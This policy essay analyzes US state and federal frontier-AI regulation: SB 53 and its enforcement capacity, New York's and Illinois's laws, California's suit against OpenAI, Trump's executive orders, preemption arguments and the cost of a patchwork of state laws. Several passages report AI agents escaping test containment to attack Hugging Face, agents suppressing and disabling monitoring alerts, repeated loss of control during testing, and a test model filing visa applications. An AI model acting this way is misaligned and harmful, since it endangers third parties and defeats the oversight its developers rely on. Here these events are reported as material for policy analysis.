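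California's Justice Department, which the attorney general runs, estimated that its share of the work would cost $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. It asked for outside consultants and eight staff, including attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, and told the appropriations committee that it could not do the work without new money. The estimate was for the July text, under which the attorney general would also have received incident reports and audit summaries. The September amendments moved the incident reports to the emergency office and dropped the audits, so the final version gave the department less to do.

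Even with the original eight posts, the department would have had too few staff to examine frontier models. They would have worked in its Consumer Protection Section, reading reports, investigating and suing. If a developer reported that a model had deceived its monitors, they would have depended on the consultants to judge how serious that was.

The state does seem to be hiring some specialists. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. But another co-author has gone to Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

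### New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois all require safety frameworks, disclosure and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The three states differ more in who can set the detailed requirements.

New York's RAISE Act comes closest to creating a regulator. It puts an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, which also has some power to write rules. According to Governor Hochul's announcement of the law, developers must report incidents to the state within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The department already supervises large companies and writes rules for them. But its examiners know banks and insurers, and their ability to oversee frontier developers is untested because the law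 does not take effect until January 2027.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is the only one of the three that requires independent audits, and Bullock worries about the vague standards for them. He considers the act well drafted and blames the vagueness more on the limits of the state government. If he is right, giving an Illinois agency the power to write audit rules would do little unless the agency also had the staff to write them.

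California has been preparing auditors before requiring audits. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, the bill to register AI auditors. This is probably the better order, because there would then be some standards for the first audits to follow. But developers with the most to hide can decline to hire a verifier until California requires it.

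### A commission by ballot measure

A proposed California ballot measure revived the idea of a dedicated state body, with much more power than SB 1047's Board. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which estimates the cost of ballot measures, reviewed it in January. The measure would have created a California AI Safety Commission, an independent body of seven appointed members with expertise in fields such as AI safety, corporate governance or the economics of technological change.

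Frontier companies would have had to register with the commission and submit plans for protecting the public from job losses, safety risks and loss of human control. The commission could have certified each plan for a year, demanded changes or revoked the certificate. Companies would also have had to give notice before expanding their systems' capabilities, and the commission could have delayed an expansion in limited circumstances. The commission could also have issued emergency orders, carried out audits and written its own regulations.

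| | SB 1047, final text (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Proposed AI Safety Commission (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes binding rules | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval | Nobody, apart from the emergency office's narrow power | The commission |
| Outside audits | Every year | None | Audits by the commission, which also certifies evaluators |
| Power to stop a model | A court, if the attorney general asks | None in the law | Emergency orders by the commission |
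| Highest civil penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | 20 percent of the company's California revenue |
| Funding | State budget | State budget | Fees and assessments on the companies |

For a company earning $2 billion a year in California, the commission's maximum fine would have been 20% of that amount, or $400 million, which is 400 times the maximum for a violation of SB 53. Executives could also have owed up to $1 million for each knowing violation, and the worst willful conduct would have been a felony carrying two to six years in prison.

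The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated the cost at tens of millions of dollars a year, at least ten times what the Justice Department wanted for SB 53. The companies would have paid most of it through fees and a yearly assessment of up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue. Raising $20 million a year from the assessment alone would have required a combined $4 billion in California revenue ($20 million ÷ 0.005).

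The measure covered only companies that did substantial AI research and development in California. A company could have escaped the commission by moving its laboratories to another state, while still selling to Californians. The Legislative Analyst's Office warned that companies might change their research and investment decisions in response to the measure. Companies would find it harder to avoid a national regulator by moving.

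California still had no such commission in November 2026, when Newsom recommended giving the state emergency powers that the measure would have included.

### The attack that SB 53 missed

OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face tested California's system six months after SB 53 took effect. About 700 AI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. But state officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

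The reason was almost certainly the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Concessions made in September 2025 had narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack, because it would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting on its own, even if nobody was injured. Wiener now says choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

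SB 53 requires developers to report one kind of incident even if no one is injured: a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That might qualify as such an incident, but the state would have to show both the deception and the added risk.

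In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The next month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. If the allegation is right, OpenAI may have broken SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The law requires a large developer to follow its own framework and publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. An outside group could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it published, so the disclosure rules can work without a large state staff, though only the attorney general can seek a penalty.

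### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. His announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), said the state was also watching the rest of the AI industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16.

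The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and the other against public nuisances. It argues as follows:

1. OpenAI knew that its experimental models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably.
2. It removed safeguards from them during testing and put them in an environment with exploitable flaws.
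3. It told the public that it ran such tests under strict control, but missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.
4. So the attack was foreseeable, OpenAI's assurances were misleading, and its testing endangers anyone who depends on a connected computer.

SB 53 would have been harder to use than the unfair competition law, which covers misleading statements to customers about any risk. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

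Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, give up any profits from them and remove the danger. He also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the penalty would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI, but it would be $5 billion if the court instead counted each of a million misled customers.

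The court order matters more than the money, since it could change how OpenAI tests its models. But a judge would have to decide what counts as adequate containment, with two opposing sets of experts and no published standard. An order would also bind only OpenAI. The company's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack, and that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That second point is no defense if the allegations are true, but it is a good argument for a rule that applies to every developer.

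According to the complaint, the investigation found that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. The investigation also shows how little a state can learn from a company that resists. Bonta says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and withheld details of the full set of incidents. He could ask a court to enforce the subpoenas, but that takes time. The FRONTIER Act would avoid some of this delay by giving a licensed verifier regular access.

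### The powers California now wants

States have passed laws on frontier AI, made developers publish their plans, and taken a leading developer to court within four months of an incident. They have not yet shown that they can test a frontier model, set a technical standard for one, or stop one in an emergency.

In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to plan stronger AI rules, reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations, released on November 18, would have the state, instead of the companies, set minimum safety standards, and would require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

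According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Government Operations Agency developed Newsom's AI safety plan with the emergency office and four outside experts, including Rob Reich, a former adviser to the federal AI Safety Institute. SB 1047 would have had the same agency write California's rules two years earlier. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt the plan or at least treat it as a minimum standard. He leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

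An emergency shutdown power would need a very different staff from the one California has budgeted for, because someone would have to judge within days, perhaps hours, whether a model was dangerous enough to turn off for every customer in the country. The estimate for the ballot measure's commission is a better guide to the cost than the eight posts for SB 53. At tens of millions of dollars a year, California would be spending more than the federal government's $10 million for CAISI. California has the largest economy of any state and could afford that, especially if developers paid, while Illinois would find it harder. But California's legislature has yet to vote for such a body.

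## The case for national rules without a new regulator

Newsom's plan for state safety standards and emergency shutdowns resembles what Adam Thierer warned Congress against a year earlier. Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that America would not have become the world leader in digital technology under "50 State Computer Bureaus" or a single "California Computer Commission" (Thierer 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). He wants Congress to write one light set of national rules and leave existing bodies to apply them. The Trump administration adopted much of this view in December 2025, but it has since begun to supervise frontier developers in ways that fit it poorly.

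### The internet precedent

In the 1990s Congress and the Clinton administration chose light national rules for the internet. Thierer argues that laws such as the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 let digital technology be "born free". American companies went on to lead almost every part of the digital economy, while Europe, in Thierer's account, regulated first and fell behind.

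This history supports preemption less than it seems to. The 1998 act restricted state taxes on the internet but left most other state laws alone. The industry grew even though states went on to write their own internet rules, and by 2018 all fifty required companies to tell people about data breaches. Congress also relied on an existing regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), to write many of the rules that carried out the 1996 act. And American companies had a huge home market and plenty of venture capital, so a comparison with Europe can't show how much of their success came from light regulation.

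The analogy to the early internet is weakest for frontier models. A bad website in 1996 could defraud its visitors, and Congress could wait to see which frauds became common before it wrote rules. Waiting makes much less sense if the first serious accident might involve an engineered pathogen. It is more reasonable for chatbots or hiring software.

Thierer also draws on a 1997 article in the *Cato Journal*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, in which the law professor Dan Burk wrote that online services might end up following the strictest state's rules everywhere. No state could then try lighter regulation, so the "laboratory of the states" would stop working. This describes frontier AI fairly well, since Texas can't offer its residents a lightly regulated model if the developer has built it to California's rules. But a federal ceiling would prevent states from trying stricter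 rules.

### Development and use

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, testified at the same hearing that the federal government should control how companies develop frontier models and states should regulate how people use them (*Kevin Frazier Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, 2025). He contrasts AI with pork. The Supreme Court has allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in certain conditions, but Frazier argues that "a pig is a pig", whereas a model trained to meet one state's rules would differ from a model trained to meet another's. Since developers train one model for the whole country, one state's rule would change the model for everyone.

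The three state frontier laws mostly require disclosure, and a developer can train one model and send reports to three states. The objection would be strong against a state law that dictated how to train a model.

Supporters of light rules think existing law already covers most harmful uses of AI. A state can sue over fraud, discrimination or a dangerous product whether or not the company used AI. The R Street Institute (2025) lists civil rights law, product recalls and consumer protection among the powers states would keep under a federal framework. California's suit against OpenAI supports this view, since it rests on two general laws. But like the other state suits, it came after the harm, and general laws don't make anyone responsible for testing a model beforehand.

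Thierer wants NIST and CAISI to oversee the safety of frontier models, and says Congress can give them "additional authority and funding". If that authority included the power to demand a model for testing, CAISI would in effect be a regulator. Frazier wants the federal government to govern "the direction and pace of AI advances" but doesn't name an office to do it. Their disagreement with people who want a national regulator is therefore narrower than the talk of computer commissions suggests, and is mostly about how much power the federal office should have and whether a developer should ever need its permission.

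### Incumbents and the case for waiting

Thierer objects that requiring permission treats developers as "guilty until proven innocent" and helps the largest of them. "Paperwork favors the powerful," he says, borrowing a line from an interview with Jennifer Pahlka, because a big company can pay people to get through it. The National Law Review essay *Preempting Fragmentation* (June 2025) adds that rules create their own defenders, because auditors will fight to keep the audits that pay them and established laboratories will defend any barrier that keeps rivals out.

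This is a serious problem for a system that licenses every developer, but a less serious one for the FRONTIER Act, which puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers.

The same essay defends the lack of a federal AI law as "a deliberate pause" that gives the country time for town halls and public debate before Congress legislates. The word "deliberate" overstates Congress's intent, since it had failed to agree on anything. AI development also continued in the meantime, and about a year after the essay appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The essay is right that a premature law can be hard to repeal, but an expiry date would address that problem more directly than waiting. Frazier recommends such dates, known as sunset clauses, to state legislatures, and Congress could use them too.

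### Preemption before replacement

Critics of this position worry that if Congress preempted the three state frontier laws before replacing them, developers' duties under those laws would lapse in the meantime. A state could still sue a company for lying to its customers, but keeping quiet about a dangerous model would usually be legal.

R Street accepts some of this risk. It wants Congress to begin with a "baseline proposal" that settles the roles of the federal government and the states, then add to it over "coming months and years", because Congress might pass nothing if it tried to settle everything at once. This plan is realistic about Congress, but developers who already had preemption would have little reason to help pass the rest. Congress could give them a reason by delaying preemption until the federal rules took effect.

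### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made uniform AI rules official policy. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and says that state-by-state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. It tells federal agencies to pressure the states until Congress creates a national standard.

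| Who acts | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Deny some federal broadband money to states on the list | March 11, 2026, for the conditions |
| All agencies | Consider withholding other grants from states that enforce such laws | None |
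| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law on deception overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |
| FCC | Consider a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce's list |
| Two White House advisers | Draft a law for Congress to pass | None |

Much of this depends on the Commerce Department's list, because the broadband penalty applies to states on it and the FCC's 90-day period doesn't start until Commerce publishes it. S&P Global Market Intelligence put the broadband funding at stake in the billions of dollars, which gives states a reason to care.

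The order requires the list to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The second category could include SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

The FTC's task rests on an unusual theory. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, so it would override a state law that made a company deceive people by forcing its model to give false answers. The theory works only against state laws that require false answers, and a rule against rejecting qualified job applicants because of their race doesn't require any.

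The order also barred the two advisers from proposing that Congress preempt lawful state rules on child safety, most matters concerning data centers, or the state's own purchase and use of AI. These limits applied only to the proposal to Congress, so the Justice Department remained free to challenge a state law on any subject, including child safety. The White House sent Congress the recommendation in March 2026, and it proposed no new rulemaking body.

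### The Colorado and Minnesota cases

The attorney general created the litigation task force on January 9, a day before the deadline, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026). The Justice Department has since backed xAI in suits against two states.

The first was against Colorado, whose law on "algorithmic discrimination" the December order had singled out. The department joined xAI's challenge to the law in April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, as saying that laws forcing companies to build "woke DEI ideology" into their products are illegal. The department's legal argument was about the law's exemption for AI systems used to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit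 Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the department argued that this exemption lets companies treat people differently because of characteristics such as race, without the justification that the Constitution requires.

According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until a judge had ruled on the company's request for an injunction. xAI would file that request once the state had finished writing its regulations. Colorado's law was also politically easy to challenge because the governor, Jared Polis, had signed it and then asked Congress to preempt laws like it.

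Minnesota banned AI "nudification" tools, which turn pictures of clothed people into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that the law restricted too much lawful speech. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

On July 31 and again on September 4, the judge refused to block the ban. His main reason was that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He also found that the ban would not irreparably harm the company. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that he said "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state. He did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment,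 and xAI appealed the same day.

A ruling on Minnesota's ban would depend on free speech, and a ruling on Colorado's exemption would depend on equal treatment. Neither ruling would settle the main argument for national rules, which is that fifty sets of AI rules burden trade between states. The two laws also don't deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

### The executive order of June 2026

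Trump's order of June 2, 2026, dealt with the cyber abilities of new models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a voluntary review would work roughly like this:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, from classified cyber tests, which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of a covered model gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
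3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.
4. The developer decides when to release the model to the public.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release to partners, and the public release may come much later. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen would fall outside the review.

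The administration was divided over how far to go. Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order in late May, and the White House had invited leading AI executives to the ceremony, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). He postponed the signing while officials argued about how to balance oversight against innovation. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, by the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

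The signed order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials therefore can't cite the order as authority to require licenses, but it doesn't limit their powers under other laws. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a license requirement on Fable 5.

### How far the administration has moved

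In July the administration was choosing which companies got access to the latest AI models, according to two people quoted in a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. That description seems fair, because a developer could refuse a White House request but, after the Fable 5 order, had good reason to worry about the consequences.

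The detailed framework for the voluntary review was still secret in mid-October. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that it exempts lower-cost "open" models, which anyone can download. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the big companies had read the rules while most open-source developers had not, and that a coalition from left and right wanted the White House to publish them. So the administration has given large companies the kind of advantage Thierer fears from a licensing body, without creating such a body. An agency would normally have made the rules through a public process.

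In September the White House turned to a written agreement. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, promised internal controls, outside audits and board committees to review the results. Trump called this "self-policing". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that, although the White House had spent the previous winter attacking state regulation, the accord also said it might eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump still opposed federal legislation, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who says that reducing the risks will take "robust legal liability" and regulation.

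The new Super Intelligence Force took its first action after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

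The administration has clearly changed its position on whether the government should supervise frontier developers. Its position on whether Congress should make that supervision law has changed much less, and it has not proposed a new regulator. Cameron initially read the June order as a drastic shift, while Akin read it as a lighter touch than the earlier draft. Events since then have mostly supported Cameron's reading.

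On December 3, the White House published deadlines for the September promises. The six companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

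## What differing state laws cost

When President Trump ordered federal agencies to fight state AI laws in December 2025, he argued that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. Supporters of preemption usually point to the number of AI bills in state legislatures. In March 2026 David Sacks cited 1,200 bills and complained that the states were "going in fifty different directions." Hayden (2026) quotes the remark in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, and disputes it. Nobody has to comply with a bill until it becomes law, and most state AI laws impose no requirements on AI companies.

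### Bills and laws

The figure of "over 1,100" AI proposals in 2025 most likely comes from MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for corporate clients. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) gives a total of 1,136 bills as of late November. The firm used a broad definition of AI, so the total includes study committees, budget items to attract AI investment, and bills on self-driving cars and facial recognition. The firm also counted some New York proposals twice, because lawmakers there often introduce matching bills in both chambers.

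The number shrinks quickly once the bills are sorted:

- Legislatures introduced 1,136 bills.
- 136 of them (12 percent) became law.
- 26 of those laws put duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Of the other 110, 65 dealt with deepfakes, 19 told public bodies how to use AI, and 26 imposed no duties on anyone.
- 10 of the 26 put duties on developers. Six of those 10 covered only companion chatbots or AI in health care.
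- One, California's SB 53, dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

MultiState's sorting slightly understates the duties on companies, because it leaves out of the 26 a few deepfake laws that also make websites remove images on request. MultiState's final count for the year, in *2025 State of State AI Policy*, was 1,208 bills and 144 laws, presumably including New York's RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in December.

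Opponents of preemption also often cite a statistic, that 69 percent of a set of state AI laws put no requirement on developers. A November 2025 article by TechCrunch (2025) applies it to more than 100 laws that 38 states had passed that year and credits "a recent study" without naming it. The set is probably the list kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* (2025) describes as about 100 measures in 38 states. Without the study's name, readers can't check what its researchers counted as a requirement. MultiState, which published its classification of each law, gives a higher figure, with 126 of 136 laws (93 percent) putting no duty on developers.

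Other people who have gone through the bills agree that the headline number is misleading. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, estimated in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"* that about 40 percent of the bills weren't really about AI and that about 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirement on developers, which leaves roughly 60 of the 1,000. He would be surprised if more than 40 a year mattered to frontier development, and most of those would never pass. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports that researchers at the university found nearly 400 of 1,500 bills in NCSL's database had nothing to do with AI. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* that the vast majority of the 1,000 bills were "not worthy of concern."

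Totals of state AI legislation vary mainly because each organization counts something different. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) focuses on bills that could change how companies operate and leaves out criminal law, elections and education, among other subjects. The forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025) also gives NCSL's total. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) used a tracker that lists only rules applying to private companies in general. For 2026, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, counts bills, while Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts laws.

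| Reported by | What it covers | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything related to AI, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| Future of Privacy Forum, from NCSL | Anything related to AI, 2025 | 1,033 | – |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills likely to affect industry, 2025 | 210 | – |
| Consumer Federation of America | General rules for private companies, to July 2025 | 56 | 6 |
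| Brennen | AI laws, 2025 | – | 159 |
| Engine | Anything related to AI, 2026 | More than 1,500 | – |
| Brennen | AI laws, to July 1, 2026 | – | 109 |

State lawmakers proposed more AI legislation in 2026 than in 2025 but were passing somewhat less. By July 1, 29 states had enacted AI laws, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025, though California and several others were still in session. Illinois was the only state about to add a frontier AI law. Connecticut adopted only one part of California's approach, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

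Laws stay in force after the year they pass, so the running total matters more to a company than any one year's count. Hayden went through 276 AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 of them, in 12 states, regulate developers or the businesses that use AI. That is far fewer than fifty different sets of rules, but it is still a lot for a small company to read. A count also can't measure cost, because one badly drafted law could cost more than a hundred laws that only set up study committees.

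### What the cost studies measured

The best-known study of what a state AI law would cost is *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which is about SB 1047. Encina Advisors, a consulting firm, finished it two weeks before the legislature's final votes, and the California Chamber of Commerce's research foundation published it. The Chamber led the business coalition against the bill and promoted the study in its *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*. Neither document lists the study's funder.

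Encina concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state. It argued that developers couldn't be sure whether the bill covered them and couldn't promise that nobody would get around a model's safeguards. To show how much California could lose, it chose an industry category in which 111,259 people earned $24 billion in 2023 and paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax.

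Encina's study doesn't estimate what compliance would cost or how many companies would leave. If 1 percent of the 111,259 jobs it counts had left California, the state would have lost about $19 million a year in income tax; if half had left, it would have lost $930 million. The study gives no basis for choosing between these figures. Its job category also covers research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, so the count includes many people who didn't work on AI. The study also describes a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32 percent, when it is 132 percent.

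The worry about who the bill would cover had some basis. Encina quoted the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) asking whether the $100 million threshold included salaries and data. The final bill counted only the cost of computing power, which mostly answers the question. A developer would have gained little by moving to Texas, since SB 1047 didn't define developers by where they were based. Even a perfect version of this study would have measured only the cost of one strict law, but the case for uniformity depends on the extra cost of having several.

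Privacy law offers a closer comparison, because states have been writing their own rules for years. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose donors include large technology companies, estimated in 2022 that fifty different state privacy laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, including $20 billion to $23 billion for small businesses. But by January 2026 only twenty states had comprehensive privacy laws, and most were modeled on Virginia's, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A national company can build its system to California's rules, but its lawyers still have to reconcile twenty definitions of "sale" and "sensitive data." That work costs money, though surely a small fraction of $100 billion.

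Recent warnings about the cost of differing AI laws don't include figures. On December 1, 2026, the technology trade association CCIA (2026) announced a report on the year's state AI bills and warned that inconsistent rules "can increase compliance costs," but the announcement didn't say by how much. The App Association, a trade group quoted by S&P Global Market Intelligence, spoke of "heavy costs on small businesses." Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026) advises companies to plan for "50 different regulatory frameworks." That is several times the number Hayden found, and the law firm sells compliance advice.

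### The three frontier laws together

Adler asked critics of state laws to point out actual contradictions between them instead of counting bills. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are a good place to look, because the same few companies have to obey all three.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one | Required |
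| Public disclosure | Risk assessment summaries with each release | Close to California's | Close to California's and New York's |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Required |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits begin in 2028 |

Suppose a developer discovers an incident at noon on March 1, 2027, and it counts under both the California and New York laws.

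- If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must alert the authorities in California by noon on March 2.
- New York must have a report by noon on March 4.
- If nobody is in imminent danger, California can wait until March 16.

New York has the shorter deadline for reporting most incidents, while California has the shorter one for the most dangerous ones. A developer that always works to the shorter deadline meets both. It has to investigate and write up each incident only once, then send copies to both states.

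The safety framework works the same way. Suppose that a good one costs $2 million to write and $50,000 to adapt for each additional state. Covering three states then costs $2.1 million, only 5 percent more than covering one, whereas writing three separate frameworks would cost $6 million. These figures are invented, but the added cost stays small as long as the states require much the same document. Engine, a critic of these laws, says that New York's final version "closely aligned" with SB 53 and that Illinois followed the same template.

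The Illinois audit adds to a developer's costs, but that cost comes from how strict Illinois's law is and would remain if every other state repealed its rules. A national law saves a company money only if it requires less than the states do together. The FRONTIER Act, with its audits and verifier assessments, could easily cost the largest developers more than the three state laws do now.

Some costs do come from the number of states:

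- Penalties add up, because California and New York could each fine a developer for the same kind of violation.
- Each state's officials can ask their own follow-up questions, and a developer's lawyers have to answer all of them consistently.
- States may define an incident differently. A developer could report everything to everyone, but that would hand evidence to attorneys general who had no right to a report. With Bonta suing OpenAI, a careful lawyer might advise against it.
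- Someone has to keep track of what each law requires, which isn't easy. Center Forward's guide to state AI laws lists yearly independent audits in the RAISE Act, but Brennen and Engine both describe audits as something Illinois added. The guide may be describing an earlier draft.

None of these differences forces a developer to break one state's law to obey another's. A serious conflict is most likely over auditing. Illinois could eventually certify its own auditors, as California is preparing to do. If each state accepted only its own auditors, or required the same risk to be measured differently, a developer would need two audits instead of one. The states could avoid this by recognizing each other's auditors.

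Frontier developers that sell in Europe also have to meet its rules. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in TechCrunch's article that AI companies already comply with tougher European regulations and that the complaint about a patchwork is really about avoiding accountability. They can't know the companies' motives, but a firm that has already documented its risks for European regulators has much of what it needs to comply with California's rules.

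### How one state's rule becomes a national one

A large state can set a standard for the whole country without any other state passing a law. It happens when three conditions hold:

1. The state's market is too valuable for companies to leave.
2. The rule applies to something a company makes once, such as a model or a published safety framework.
3. Keeping a separate version for that state would cost more than following its rule everywhere.

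State rules about building models tend to affect the whole country, while rules about how a product behaves often affect only the state that passed them. Suppose a California testing rule adds $5 million to the cost of a model, and training a second model for the other 49 states would cost $200 million. The developer would test one model and sell it everywhere, so people in Nevada would also get a model tested to California's standard. Now suppose a state requires chatbots to remind teenagers every three hours to take a break. A company can turn on the reminder for users in that state for a few thousand dollars, and will probably leave it off elsewhere if reminders drive customers away.

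State legislatures also copy each other's laws, as New York and Illinois did with California's. Companies have a reason to encourage this, since a second law costs little to follow if it resembles the first. OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills, endorsed the one in Illinois as part of the "reverse federalism" that Lehane has since promoted.

This cuts the cost of the patchwork but strengthens the complaint that Nevadans have no vote on California's rules. It also gives a single extreme law more reach, and one such law could cost more than the three frontier laws combined. According to Engine, Tennessee's SB 1493 makes it a felony to knowingly train an AI system to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, lets people sue for $150,000, and lets courts order the model retrained. Read literally, that would cover every major chatbot. A developer can't comply by making a separate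 version for Tennessee, because the crime is training the model. It would have to change the model for the whole country or hope that the courts read the law narrowly.

### Start-ups and companies that use AI

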